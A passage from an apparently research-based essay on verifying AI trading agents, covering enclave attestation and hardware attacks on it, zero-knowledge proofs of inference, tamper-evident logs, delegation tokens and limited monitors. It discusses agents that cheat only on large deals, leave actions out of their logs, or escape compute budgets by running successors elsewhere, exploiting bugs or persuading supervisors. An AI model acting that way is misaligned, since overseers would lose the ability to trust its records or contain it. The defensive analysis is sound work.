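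The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The researchers compared it with the same compressed model outside the enclave and with an uncompressed version on a GPU:

| Setup | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
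| Processor without enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU without enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave raised the price by a factor of 2.2, mainly because it needed a larger machine, and reduced the speed by about 10%. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that figure matches the processor without an enclave. Their own prices make the enclave about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. They expected a version on GPUs with TEE support to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference (running a trained model), but noted that this protection did not yet extend across several GPUs. The Blackwell paper describes a system that now encrypts the links between GPUs, which makes larger models possible.

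With an attested audit, the developer can't submit one model for testing and deploy another, though the model itself may still recognise a test.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attested a program closer to the policy wrapper of the previous section. Their TEE loads a public program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, then loads the developer's private agent inside it. For each response, the TEE signs the measurement of the public program together with a hash of the input and the response. The researchers altered the checking program 10 times and the attestation and response 100 times each. Verification detected every change.

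Running the checks and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Each attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. Because the enclave has to hold all its software in memory, the machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour, though that was still only $0.19. These figures don't include protecting a language model. The agent used GPT-5.1 through its provider's ordinary service, so a user still had to trust that provider to run the model it claimed to run.

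The attested program can also perform poorly. In a test by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, one of the checkers, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because its code is public, a malicious developer can also search privately for harmful responses that it will approve. The researchers therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. They add that a private agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the checks, and suggest restricting it to a prompt.

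### When the counterpart owns the hardware

Everything so far depends on the manufacturer's signing key staying inside the processor. Birkholz and colleagues say that in many cases the owner of a device must not be able to extract its keys, because anyone who has them can forge attestations.

In September and October 2025, academic researchers disclosed two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke this assumption. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that, with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment, the researchers obtained signing keys and produced false attestations that Intel's standard verification accepted. TEE.fail worked against the latest generation of processors. SecurityWeek reported that it also affected AMD's TEEs and undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the processors beside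 the GPUs.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD does sometimes go beyond its stated scope. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it offered updates for a different flaw that also required physical access to exploit.

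This risk may be tolerable for a bank that rents machines from a cloud company, because an attacker would have to get past guards and tamper with a live server. In the swap, however, the potential attacker is the counterpart. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail requires both physical access and a compromised operating system. A firm that owns its server has that access and can compromise the operating system itself.

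The attacker also has to pay for the equipment only once. Suppose each point in the swap is worth $100, so that cheating a cooperator earns a firm $200 more than shipping. Equipment costing $1,000 would then pay for itself after five swaps, and the firm could keep cheating without spending more until somebody noticed and stopped accepting the key. A deposit, by contrast, puts money at risk in every swap. An attestation from a server in the counterpart's own building is therefore weak evidence when the stakes are high or there are many deals.

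The two firms could rent machines from a cloud company that neither controls. But an attestation does not necessarily show where the machine is. According to the essay on physical integrity, anyone can run Google's published firmware at home and get an attestation that looks the same as one from Google's data centre, because Google doesn't sign a statement that the processor is in its custody. Microsoft and Amazon do sign such statements, and Google was reportedly working on one. Intel has also designed a standard way for any hosting company to vouch for a particular processor, but the tools for it were not yet available. Every decentralised network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so.

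This puts the cloud company in the trusted base. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, attributes this dependence to the design of recent TEEs, which sacrifices resistance to physical attack to keep overhead low. Governments can secretly compel a cloud company to cooperate, and guarding the building doesn't stop every attack. Tom's Hardware reported a 2026 finding that a malicious cloud host could forge AMD attestations without touching the machine.

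Agents can run the same program on several companies' machines and compare the results. This makes false results easier to detect but leaks more likely. If each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest, all three are dishonest only 0.1% of the time, so an honest company will nearly always expose a false result. But the chance of a leak rises from 10% with one company to 27% with three.

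### Proving the output instead of the machine

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs can let a counterpart verify which model a firm ran without having to trust the processor's manufacturer. The firm first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. With each answer, the firm supplies a proof that running the committed model on the given input produces that answer. The counterpart checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

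Checking a computation can be much faster than repeating it. Suppose a firm claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third, *C*. The counterpart can choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying *A* and *B* the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million. Proofs of inference use more elaborate random tests, which work on committed numbers that the counterpart can't see.

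*NanoZK* (2026) splits a model into its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. The firm runs the model once and publishes a hash of the numbers that pass from each layer to the next. It then proves separately that each layer turned its input into its output. The counterpart checks every proof and whether the commitment to the weights matches the one for the model that the firm announced. Many computers can work on the proofs at the same time because each proof can be produced independently.

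### How long a proof takes

The main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proof. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that zkGPT, a system for small language models, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine had generated in under a tenth of a second, about 1,560 times as long. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as ordinary inference for a model with 7 billion parameters.

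The fastest recent results cover much larger models. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters, or about 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens. That is 40 to 64 times faster than the published rate for zkLLM, though part of the difference comes from better hardware. Sable doesn't hide the weights, but this matters less if the firm uses a model that anyone can download, because the counterpart then only needs to know that the firm ran it. Among much smaller models, *Jolt Atlas* (2026) proved one with a quarter of a million parameters on a laptop.

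| Parameters | System | What it proved | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 million | Jolt Atlas | One run of the model | 14 s | *Jolt Atlas* |
| 270 million | DeepProve | 1,024 tokens | 1,278 s | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| 7 billion | zkLLM | 1,024 tokens | 33.6 s | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| 8 billion | zkPyTorch | One token | 150 s | *Toward Web 4.0* |
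| 32 billion | Sable, without hiding the weights | 1,000 tokens | 15–24 s (calculated) | *Sable* |

These numbers are hard to compare because the systems ran on different hardware and proved somewhat different statements. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388.3 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, more than ten times the figure in the table. Proving time also depends on whether a system proves each token separately. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, which assumes a separate proof for every token. A single pass over the finished text can check all the tokens together, which avoids most of that work.

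*Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of inference. It judged that the method still needed research and development before anyone could use it with the largest models.

Partial proofs take less computation. In the lightweight protocol tested against zkLLM, the firm commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along one path. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of layers, and tried this once on a model with 70 billion parameters. If a firm falsifies one layer out of 80, a sample of eight has a 10% chance of including it. A larger deposit can make up for the lower chance of detection. If cheating gains the firm 2, as in the swap, and the sample exposes it with probability *s*, the deposit must exceed 2/*s*. This threshold is 2 when detection is certain and rises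 to 20 when the chance of detection is 10%.

### Choosing between hardware and proofs

| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The program that the TEE loaded, including code around the model | One calculation by the committed model |
| Measured overhead | Responses 25% to 38% slower for an attested wrapper; price 2.2 times as high for an attested model on a processor | 249 to 341 times ordinary inference for zkLLM with 7 billion parameters |
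| Trusted base | The manufacturer, the firmware and whoever holds the machine | The mathematical assumptions, the proof software and sometimes whoever set up the system |
| How it could fail | Somebody extracts a signing key | Somebody finds an error in the proof system |

Some proof systems need a set-up step that generates public parameters from a secret number. Anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs, so real users would want many independent parties to generate it together. The experiments in *Seal, Then Sample* used test parameters that the researchers generated themselves, which are adequate for measuring speed but not for a deal between strangers.

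For most agents that run on large models, attestation on a third party's hardware is the only practical choice at present. But a firm doesn't have to prove anything about its language model if a short program makes the final decision. FairBot might take a long time to find a proof that the counterpart will ship, but once it does, the firm only has to show that it holds a valid one. If the search fails, FairBot keeps its goods, so the firm has no cooperation to demonstrate and never has to prove that the search failed.

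The firm could still leave the parcel in the warehouse after proving that FairBot chose to ship it. To prevent this, the agents could give the proof to a smart contract that takes the firm's deposit unless a carrier's receipt follows.

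## Records of an agent's origin and history

Attestation can show a counterpart which program an agent is running now, but not who wrote it, what it was trained on, how it has changed since, or how it treated past counterparts. A provenance record provides tamper-evident evidence of this history. A short program like FairBot may hardly need one, because a counterpart can read its code. The record matters more for an agent built on a language model, because nobody can predict its behaviour by reading its weights.

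### A common format for histories

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has published a general format for provenance. W3C's *PROV DM* describes a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent, so the term covers people and companies as well as programs.

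Suppose the second firm trains an existing language model further on its past orders, which produces a purchasing agent. An engineer later updates the agent, and the new version carries out swap 17. In a simplified form of W3C's notation, the record would look like this:

| Question | Entries |
|---|---|
| Who built the agent? | `wasAssociatedWith(training, developer)` |
| From which data and code? | `used(training, base-model)`, `used(training, orders-2025)`, `used(training, training-code)`, `wasGeneratedBy(agent-v1, training)` |
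| What changed afterwards? | `used(update, agent-v1)`, `wasGeneratedBy(agent-v2, update)`, `wasDerivedFrom(agent-v2, agent-v1)`, `wasAssociatedWith(update, engineer)` |
| Who authorised it? | `actedOnBehalfOf(agent-v2, second-firm)` |
| What did it do? | `wasAssociatedWith(swap-17, agent-v2)`, `wasGeneratedBy(shipping-order-17, swap-17)` |

If each file's entry includes its hash, a counterpart can check that the attested program is agent-v2. The record lists agent-v2 both as an entity, because the update produced it, and as a PROV agent, because it is responsible for the swap. W3C allows this so that PROV can describe the history of the agents themselves.

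The entry `wasDerivedFrom` is a stronger claim than the two entries above it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. In the same way, a training program can load a file of orders and then ignore it. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides what counts as a derivation.

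*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the format to AI agents that take part in larger workflows. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what influenced an agent's decision from what supported it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause it to cancel an order without being a good reason to cancel. The paper surveys 71 works on recording what agents do and finds that few of them report protecting the records against tampering.

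That protection has to come from somewhere other than the format, since a dishonest firm can write false entries in perfect PROV.

### Signatures and hash chains

The second firm can start by signing each entry, so that nobody without its key can alter one unnoticed. But the firm itself can still delete a signed entry, or write and sign a new one.

A hash chain makes this harder. Each entry gets a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it:

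*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is entry number *i*, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two texts end to end. If somebody alters entry 5, *h*₅ and every later hash change. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents.

The chain is useful only if somebody outside the firm holds a recent hash. Otherwise the firm can alter entry 5 and recompute everything that follows, or cut off the end of the log. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log missing its last ten entries looks the same as one that never had them. A firm can prevent both kinds of tampering by regularly sending its latest hash to its counterparts or a public timestamping service.

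### Merkle trees and the log with a million entries

Hash chains are slow to check. If a log has a million entries and a counterpart holds only the last hash, an agent must supply data for every later entry to prove that the first one is in the log. Even if the chain is built so that a 32-byte hash can stand in for each entry, the proof takes about 32 megabytes.

A Merkle tree needs far less. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left. In a log of eight entries, A to H, the firm can show that C is included by supplying C and three hashes: one for D, one for A and B together, and one for E to H together. The counterpart hashes C and combines the result with D's hash, then with the hash for A and B, and finally with the hash for E to H. If the final result equals the root the counterpart already holds,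 C is in the log. To pass off a different entry as C, the firm would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

Each extra hash doubles the size of the log that the proof can cover. Because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof.

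The same tree can show that a log has only grown. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines a consistency proof, which links an old root to a new one and needs at most 21 hashes for a million entries. Suppose the firm logged a broken promise in May and gave its counterparts the root. If it deletes the entry in June, it can't produce a consistency proof from May's root to June's.

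Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of such logs. Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm which public key belongs to which website, and a certificate issued mistakenly or dishonestly lets somebody impersonate the site. Site owners can search public logs for certificates they never requested, though the logs don't prevent impersonation.

A dishonest log operator can still show different customers different versions of the log. The second firm could keep one version in which it cheated the first firm and another in which it didn't, and each would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Customers can catch the firm if they compare the roots they received, or if they all take the root from one public place.

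### Events that never reach the log

Suppose the second firm's log contains a million honoured swaps, and its root has been public all year. The firm can prove in 640 bytes that any one of those swaps is in the log. It may also have cheated in a thousand other swaps and logged none of them. The root depends only on the entries the firm logged, so it would be the same whether or not the firm had cheated in those other swaps.

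*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that an auditor can't confirm that an agent obeyed the rules from the agent's own log alone. The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent made two permitted transactions and logged both. In the other, it also made a forbidden third transaction and didn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who sees nothing else must give the same verdict. Whether the auditor decides that the agent obeyed the rules or broke them, the verdict would be wrong in one of the two histories. The auditor therefore can't reach either verdict, even if signatures and hashes protect the log.

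Zhao and colleagues illustrate the remedy with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. To make the claim checkable, they narrow it to emails with attachments sent in March, each of which must be approved in advance for its specific recipient and attachment. Three separate systems keep records: the agent, the server that issues approvals, and the gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through.

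- For one email, all three records agree, so it met the policy.
- For another, the agent logged that a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval. This one email disproves the firm's claim.
- For a third, the server's log for that hour is lost. Nobody can tell whether the email had approval.
- The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account where the agent's signed and chained log has three. Somebody else may have used the account, so even this doesn't prove a breach.

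One confirmed violation refutes a claim of good conduct, but supporting the claim requires independent records that would have caught any violation. In the swap, the carrier could keep these records. If every parcel has to go through the carrier, a counterpart can compare its list of promised and delivered parcels with the agent's own log.

*Hearsay* (Zhao et al., 2026) supports the argument with an experiment. It compared the record written by an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, with a ledger kept outside the harness that holds every request to the model and every reply. A simple program looked for items that appeared in only one of the two. When 28 omissions and fabrications were planted in the records, a hash chain kept by the harness flagged none of them, while comparison with the outside ledger flagged all 28. However, the ledger only shows what the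 agent wrote. If the agent wrote "the goods have left the warehouse," the ledger is evidence that it made this claim, but not that the goods left.

Designers of logging systems differ in how openly they acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) says that it doesn't try to provide completeness. *Mandato* (2026), which checks an agent's actions against signed instructions, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. Zhao and colleagues' argument implies that this can be true only of actions that can't bypass Mandato's checks.

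### Evidence about training

The entry `used(training, orders-2025)` is hard to verify because the training happened in the past, on the developer's own computers. A signature on the entry shows only who made the claim.

In 2021, researchers proposed a method called proof-of-learning. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model's weights and the data used between them. A checker picks some of the intervals between snapshots, repeats the training for each, and compares the results with the saved weights. If a developer faked 10 of 1,000 intervals and the checker repeats 50 at random, the checker has about a 40% chance of repeating at least one of the faked ones.

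The comparison has to allow small differences, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Later researchers exploited this tolerance by building series of snapshots that passed the check but took much less computation than honest training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a related scheme for checking which data a model learned from. It relies partly on a model's unusually good fit to data it has just seen, so a snapshot should show traces of the data that supposedly came right before it. A few harmful examples among billions may leave too little trace to detect.

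In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include recomputation among the ways states could check one another's AI development, but they list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open problem. They add that the checker would probably need its own trusted computers. It would also need access to the weights and data, which competing firms are unlikely to give each other.

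Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that exposure, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer, because training takes many steps, each depends on the last, and many involve chance. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare the costs:

| System | Parameters | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | 1,000 | Training of a simple statistical model | 600 s |
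| Confidential-DPproof | 41,000 | Training that satisfied a stated privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | 3.5 million | One training step | 328 s |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 s |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | A test result of the finished model | 41–59 s |

If the proofs ran one after another, Kaizen would take 102 days to prove 10,000 training steps for a model less than a hundredth the size of the smallest language model in the table.

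The impressive result in the last row is for zkLLMPoT, which proves how well a finished model predicts test texts, not how it was trained. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The proof takes little compute because it doesn't cover the training steps, and Liang and colleagues themselves warn against reading it as a guarantee of provenance. Their times, including 131 seconds for 13 billion parameters, are sums of separate measurements for parts of the calculation, on made-up inputs.

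Proofs of fine-tuning may become practical sooner. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) limits the training to a small set of added weights and reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step in its faster setting. At that rate, 10,000 steps take about 47 hours. A laptop can check the final 4.1-megabyte proof in under a fifth of a second. The second firm could perhaps use this method to prove how it adapted a public model to its own orders, but the proof would not cover the public model's origin.

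### Who authorised the agent

A counterpart also needs to know whom it is dealing with and what that agent may agree to. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. Their scheme uses three signed files, called tokens:

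| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User ID token | The login provider | Who the principal is |
| Agent ID token | The login provider, after the principal registers the agent | An identifier for the agent, and optionally its documentation, abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | The principal, who signs it | Hashes of the other two tokens, what the agent may do, and when the permission ends |

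In the swap, the second firm's delegation token might allow its agent to trade up to 100 sensors until Friday. The first firm checks the signature, hashes and date, and confirms with the login provider that the two ID tokens are genuine. It then knows that a promise of 80 sensors binds a real company it can sue, but that a promise of 500 isn't binding because it exceeds the agent's limit.

Ordinary language is the easiest way for a principal to write an agent's limits, but a model may misread a phrase like "sensitive data," or a counterpart may trick it into doing so. Machine-readable rules are precise but tedious to write, so South and colleagues suggest that a model translate the principal's instructions into rules about which files, accounts and services the agent can reach, and that the principal approve the result. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, even if somebody deceives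 the agent. Asking the principal to confirm each action works less well, because people who see too many requests stop reading them.

Companies have since introduced protocols for agents that make purchases. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, OpenAI and Stripe have a protocol for checkout, and Visa has one that identifies agents to merchants. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains many of the internet's protocols, has a broader proposal called AIMS, which was still a draft in September 2026, according to Zhao and colleagues. Under the draft, a click in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorisation. But its minimum list of things to log includes the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log can meet that minimum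 without showing whether an approved email went to the approved person.

Copying an agent can also let it exceed its spending limit. If a mandate allows an agent to spend $100 and two copies of the agent show it to two sellers at once, both sellers may accept it. *Provable Authority* describes an extension of Google's protocol under which each mandate works only once. The paper's own design also sets aside part of the principal's total limit before each deal goes through. Both remedies need a shared service that sellers check before they accept, and the parties must trust that service too.

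### An induction over versions

An operator can update an agent's code, or the agent can rewrite it, so a counterpart may be dealing with the tenth version. If somebody checked the first version carefully, the record can extend that check to the tenth by mathematical induction.

Let *P*(*v*) mean that version *v* has some property, for example that it always ships when it can prove that its counterpart will. The argument needs two kinds of evidence:

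1. A checker examined the original version and found that *P*(*v*₀) is true.
2. For every later change, a checker showed that the change preserves the property: if *P*(*v*ᵢ) is true, so is *P*(*v*ᵢ₊₁).

It follows that *P*(*v*₁) is true, therefore *P*(*v*₂), and so on up to the current version.

The argument fails if even one change goes unchecked. Suppose nobody checked the change from version 3 to version 4, which added the line "keep the goods if the counterpart is the first firm." Versions 5 to 10 correct spelling mistakes in the agent's messages, and each of these six changes passes its check because it doesn't make the agent any worse. These checks show that version 10 has the property if version 4 does. But version 4 doesn't have it, and the added line is still in version 10, so the checks on the other changes give no assurance about version 10.

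A full check of any version from 4 onwards would repair the chain by providing a new starting point. For a short program, it is better to check version 10 directly than to rely on the history. The induction is worthwhile when checking a change takes much less work than checking the whole agent.

It is harder for a firm to leave a lasting change out of the record than a temporary swap. Each check records the program's hash before and after a change. The hash after one change must match the hash before the next, and the last hash must match the attested program. If the firm omits the change to version 4, the entries on either side of it no longer match. But if the firm replaces version 10 with DefectBot on Friday and restores version 10 on Monday, it can omit both changes and the remaining hashes will still match. The counterpart therefore needs a fresh attestation for each deal.

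As with attestation, a version's hash has to cover the agent's notes as well as its program, so every new note is a change that somebody has to check. To support the claim that a deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao and colleagues also require matching identifiers for the model, the tool descriptions, and controls such as approval steps.

Real checks are less certain than proofs, and small errors add up. If each change has an independent 1% chance of breaking the property unnoticed, the chance of at least one unnoticed break in 100 changes is 63%. Tolerances add up too. If a tester approves any version that ships at most one percentage point less often than its predecessor, thirty approved updates could lower an agent's shipping rate from 95% to 65%. The tester can prevent this drift by comparing each version with the original.

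An agent that modifies itself shouldn't be the only judge of its changes, since a bad version could approve a worse one. Löb's theorem limits what even an honest version can prove about its successor. Suppose each version does only what it can prove is safe. Before handing over to a successor that works the same way, it would want to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, but a sound formal system can't prove this about its own proofs. The current version can prove that its successor acts only after finding a proof, because that is a fact about the successor's code, but it has to assume that the proof system is reliable. The same problem arises when one monitor hands its duties to another.

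### From a good history to good conduct

Suppose the record is complete, every change passed its check, and the agent has honoured 100 small swaps in a row. How confidently we can predict that it will honour the next one depends on which kinds of agent could have produced that record.

Suppose the first firm thinks an agent could be one of three kinds. An honest agent always ships. A careless cheat keeps its goods in one swap out of 20, at random. A patient cheat honours every small swap and waits to cheat on a large one.

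| Kind of agent | Probability before seeing the record | Probability after 100 honoured small swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 88.8% |
| Careless cheat | 10% | 0.07% |
| Patient cheat | 10% | 11.1% |

The careless cheat would have had only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 swaps without cheating, so the record practically rules it out. The patient cheat was certain to produce the same record as the honest agent, so even another thousand small swaps wouldn't separate the two. The first firm should be very confident about the next small swap, but for a large one, the risk of a patient cheat is slightly higher than it assumed at the start.

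A spotless history can also result from selection. If an operator starts 100 agents that each cheat half the time, about three of them will have clean records after five swaps. The operator can retire the rest and advertise those three. Delegation tokens help if they tie every agent to the same operator, because customers can then ask for the records of all 100.

A program's history can be better evidence than a person's, because if the hash covers the agent's notes as well as its code, a counterpart can know that the agent is identical to the one earlier counterparts dealt with. It can also count the experience of every identical copy. But the history is evidence only about situations like the recorded ones. An agent that has handled swaps worth $100 has no record for a swap worth $100,000, so for that deal the first firm would do better to ask for a deposit.

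## Monitors with limits that others can check

A clean record is weak evidence about the next large deal, because a patient cheat can have one too. A counterpart could therefore ask for a monitor, a program that observes the agent while it works. To be useful, the monitor needs access to the agent's code, its notes and perhaps its orders, which may contain the prices and weak points that the agent wants to hide. If the monitor can also block orders or trigger penalties, whoever controls it has power over the agent. A monitor that is better at catching cheats can also do more harm if its controller misuses it.

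A limited monitor is meant to resolve this dilemma, because the agents can check the limits on its task, resources, powers and outputs before they give it access.

### The limited daimon

Douglas Reay describes a program of this kind in *Daimons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The name is close to "daemon", the Unix term for a process that somebody starts for a given purpose and leaves to run on its own. A limited daimon is a process that one or more AIs create with fixed, finite resources and a fixed, finite purpose. It may not change that purpose or try to obtain more resources.

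A limit on speed has to be paired with a limit on total use, because a slow process that never stops can still use any amount of computing. Reay's example is a process that may send only so much data per second and no more than 10,000 units in total. He also defines an unlimited daimon. It too is forbidden to seek more resources, but its creators can keep supplying them for as long as they find it useful.

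Several AIs can pool resources for one daimon. If 100 AIs want somebody to watch for asteroids, and the job takes 1,000 units, each can lend the daimon 10 units instead of using 1,000 on its own search.

### Peter and Paul's watchdog

Reay applies the idea to two AIs, Peter and Paul, who want to know whether they can trust each other. They create a watchdog together:

1. Both can read the watchdog's source code. Neither can read its working memory, apart from the part that holds its published results.
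2. Each lends it resources and gives it a token that lets it read his own source code and values as they change.
3. The watchdog searches what it reads for patterns on a list of forbidden ones.
4. It publishes a warning if it finds one. Otherwise, it reports that Peter and Paul are currently law-abiding. If it lacks the resources to read one of the programs, it reports that instead.

Because the watchdog can make the last of these reports, Paul can't escape inspection by padding his program with useless comments until it is too long to check. If he tries, he and Peter can agree to lend the watchdog more resources, Paul can remove the padding, or Peter can stop trusting him. Strictly speaking, the watchdog is an unlimited daimon because they lend it resources month by month, but it can't use more in any month than they have agreed.

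Reay assumes that nobody has broken the security of the network that runs the daimon, because that security enforces the budget. Peter and Paul also need attestation twice, once to confirm that the watchdog they read is the one running and once to confirm that the programs it reads are the ones that act for them. In *Trustworthy Computing*, Reay also proposes a society of AIs that relies on such programs.

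### Subgoals and finite budgets

One commenter on *Daimons* objected that Reay had banned the wrong thing, because the danger comes from subgoals. An agent seldom has a reason to change its final goal, since that would make it less likely to achieve its current one. But nobody can forbid subgoals altogether, because a daimon that has to bake a cake must first find the ingredients. Becoming more intelligent is a useful subgoal for almost any task.

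Reay agreed that a daimon must be able to set subgoals and relied on its computing budget to contain them. In his example, a researcher gives a daimon 10,000 units of computing to answer one question. If the daimon uses 9,000 units to make itself more efficient, it has only 1,000 left for the question and will probably give a worse answer than if it had used more than half the budget on the question. The researcher can repeat the test with larger budgets and watch how the daimon divides them.

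A simple model shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that spending *s* units on self-improvement makes every remaining unit 1 + *s*/2,000 times as productive. With a budget of *B*, the daimon's output is

(*B* − *s*)(1 + *s*/2,000),

which is highest at *s* = (*B* − 2,000)/2. With 10,000 units, the daimon does best to spend 4,000 on itself, for an output of 18,000. It would produce 10,000 with no self-improvement and only 5,500 if it spent 9,000 units that way. If the budget is 2,000 or less, it has no reason to improve itself at all. But this threshold depends on how easily the daimon can improve. If 2,000 were 100 in the formula, self-improvement would pay with any budget above 100, and the researcher may not know the true figure beforehand.

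In another essay, *The advantage of not being open-ended*, Reay adds a pause for approval. A program that can improve other programs, including itself, first gets 10,000 processor cycles to propose how it will divide a further 10 million between improving itself and improving a chess program, then stops until somebody approves the division. A checker less capable than the program may be able to judge one proposal, but could hardly follow the program if it kept revising its plans as it became more capable.

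A commenter replied that both the goal and the budget have to be finite. If a chess program can always be improved, the AI has a reason to look for ways around its limits, such as running a successor on another computer, exploiting a bug or talking its supervisor into a larger budget. The supervisor can then only hope that the AI doesn't find one.

Both limits are easy to set for the watchdog, because comparing a file with a list is a finite task that a short program can do without any ability to plan. The objection about subgoals applies only if the watchdog is itself a capable AI. However, a simple program can establish less than a capable AI could.

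### What a monitor can learn from code

Even a monitor with unlimited resources could not answer every question about a program. By Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no program can decide for all programs whether their behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

To see why, suppose a watchdog could always determine whether a program will ever keep the goods. For any program X that has no access to the warehouse, we could write a second program that runs X and then keeps the goods. The second program keeps the goods exactly when X finishes, so the watchdog's verdict on it would show whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every X.

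The theorem allows useful monitors, because a monitor doesn't have to classify every program. Peter and Paul's watchdog can report that the answer is unknown. It also searches the program's text for listed patterns, which is always possible, although Paul may be able to write a forbidden instruction in a form that isn't on the list. To find out what a program does in its first million steps on a particular input, the watchdog can run it for that many steps.

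Paul can also write his program to be easy to check, for example by avoiding loops that could run forever. Linux, the operating system on most servers, requires this of the small "eBPF" programs that users add to its core. Its checker rejects any program that it can't prove will finish and stay within its permitted memory. It also rejects some harmless programs, which their authors then have to rewrite.

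Another way is to make Paul supply the evidence. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a rule, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. For some rules, a compiler can generate the proof automatically. Paul then does the hard work of finding the proof, and the watchdog needs only enough resources to check it.

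### What a monitor can enforce by watching

None of these methods works well on the weights of a large neural network, so a monitor may have to watch what the agent does. Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if it sees each step in advance and can halt the agent before it takes that step.

One of his examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file, which could prevent leaks. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in the first, where the program may do anything, and moves to the second when the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

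Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are requirements that something bad never happens. His argument uses three facts about the monitor:

- It sees only the run in front of it, so its verdict can't depend on what the agent might have done in other runs.
- It can't excuse a violation in the hope that the agent will make up for it later, because the run might end at any moment.
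- If it is ever going to reject a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

The following rules show where the boundary lies:

| Rule | Enforceable by watching and halting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send no message after reading a file | Yes | The monitor can halt the agent just before it sends |
| Provide the service at some time after payment | No | The agent could always still provide it later |
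| Provide the service within 60 seconds of payment | No | The violation has a definite moment, but halting the agent doesn't stop the clock |
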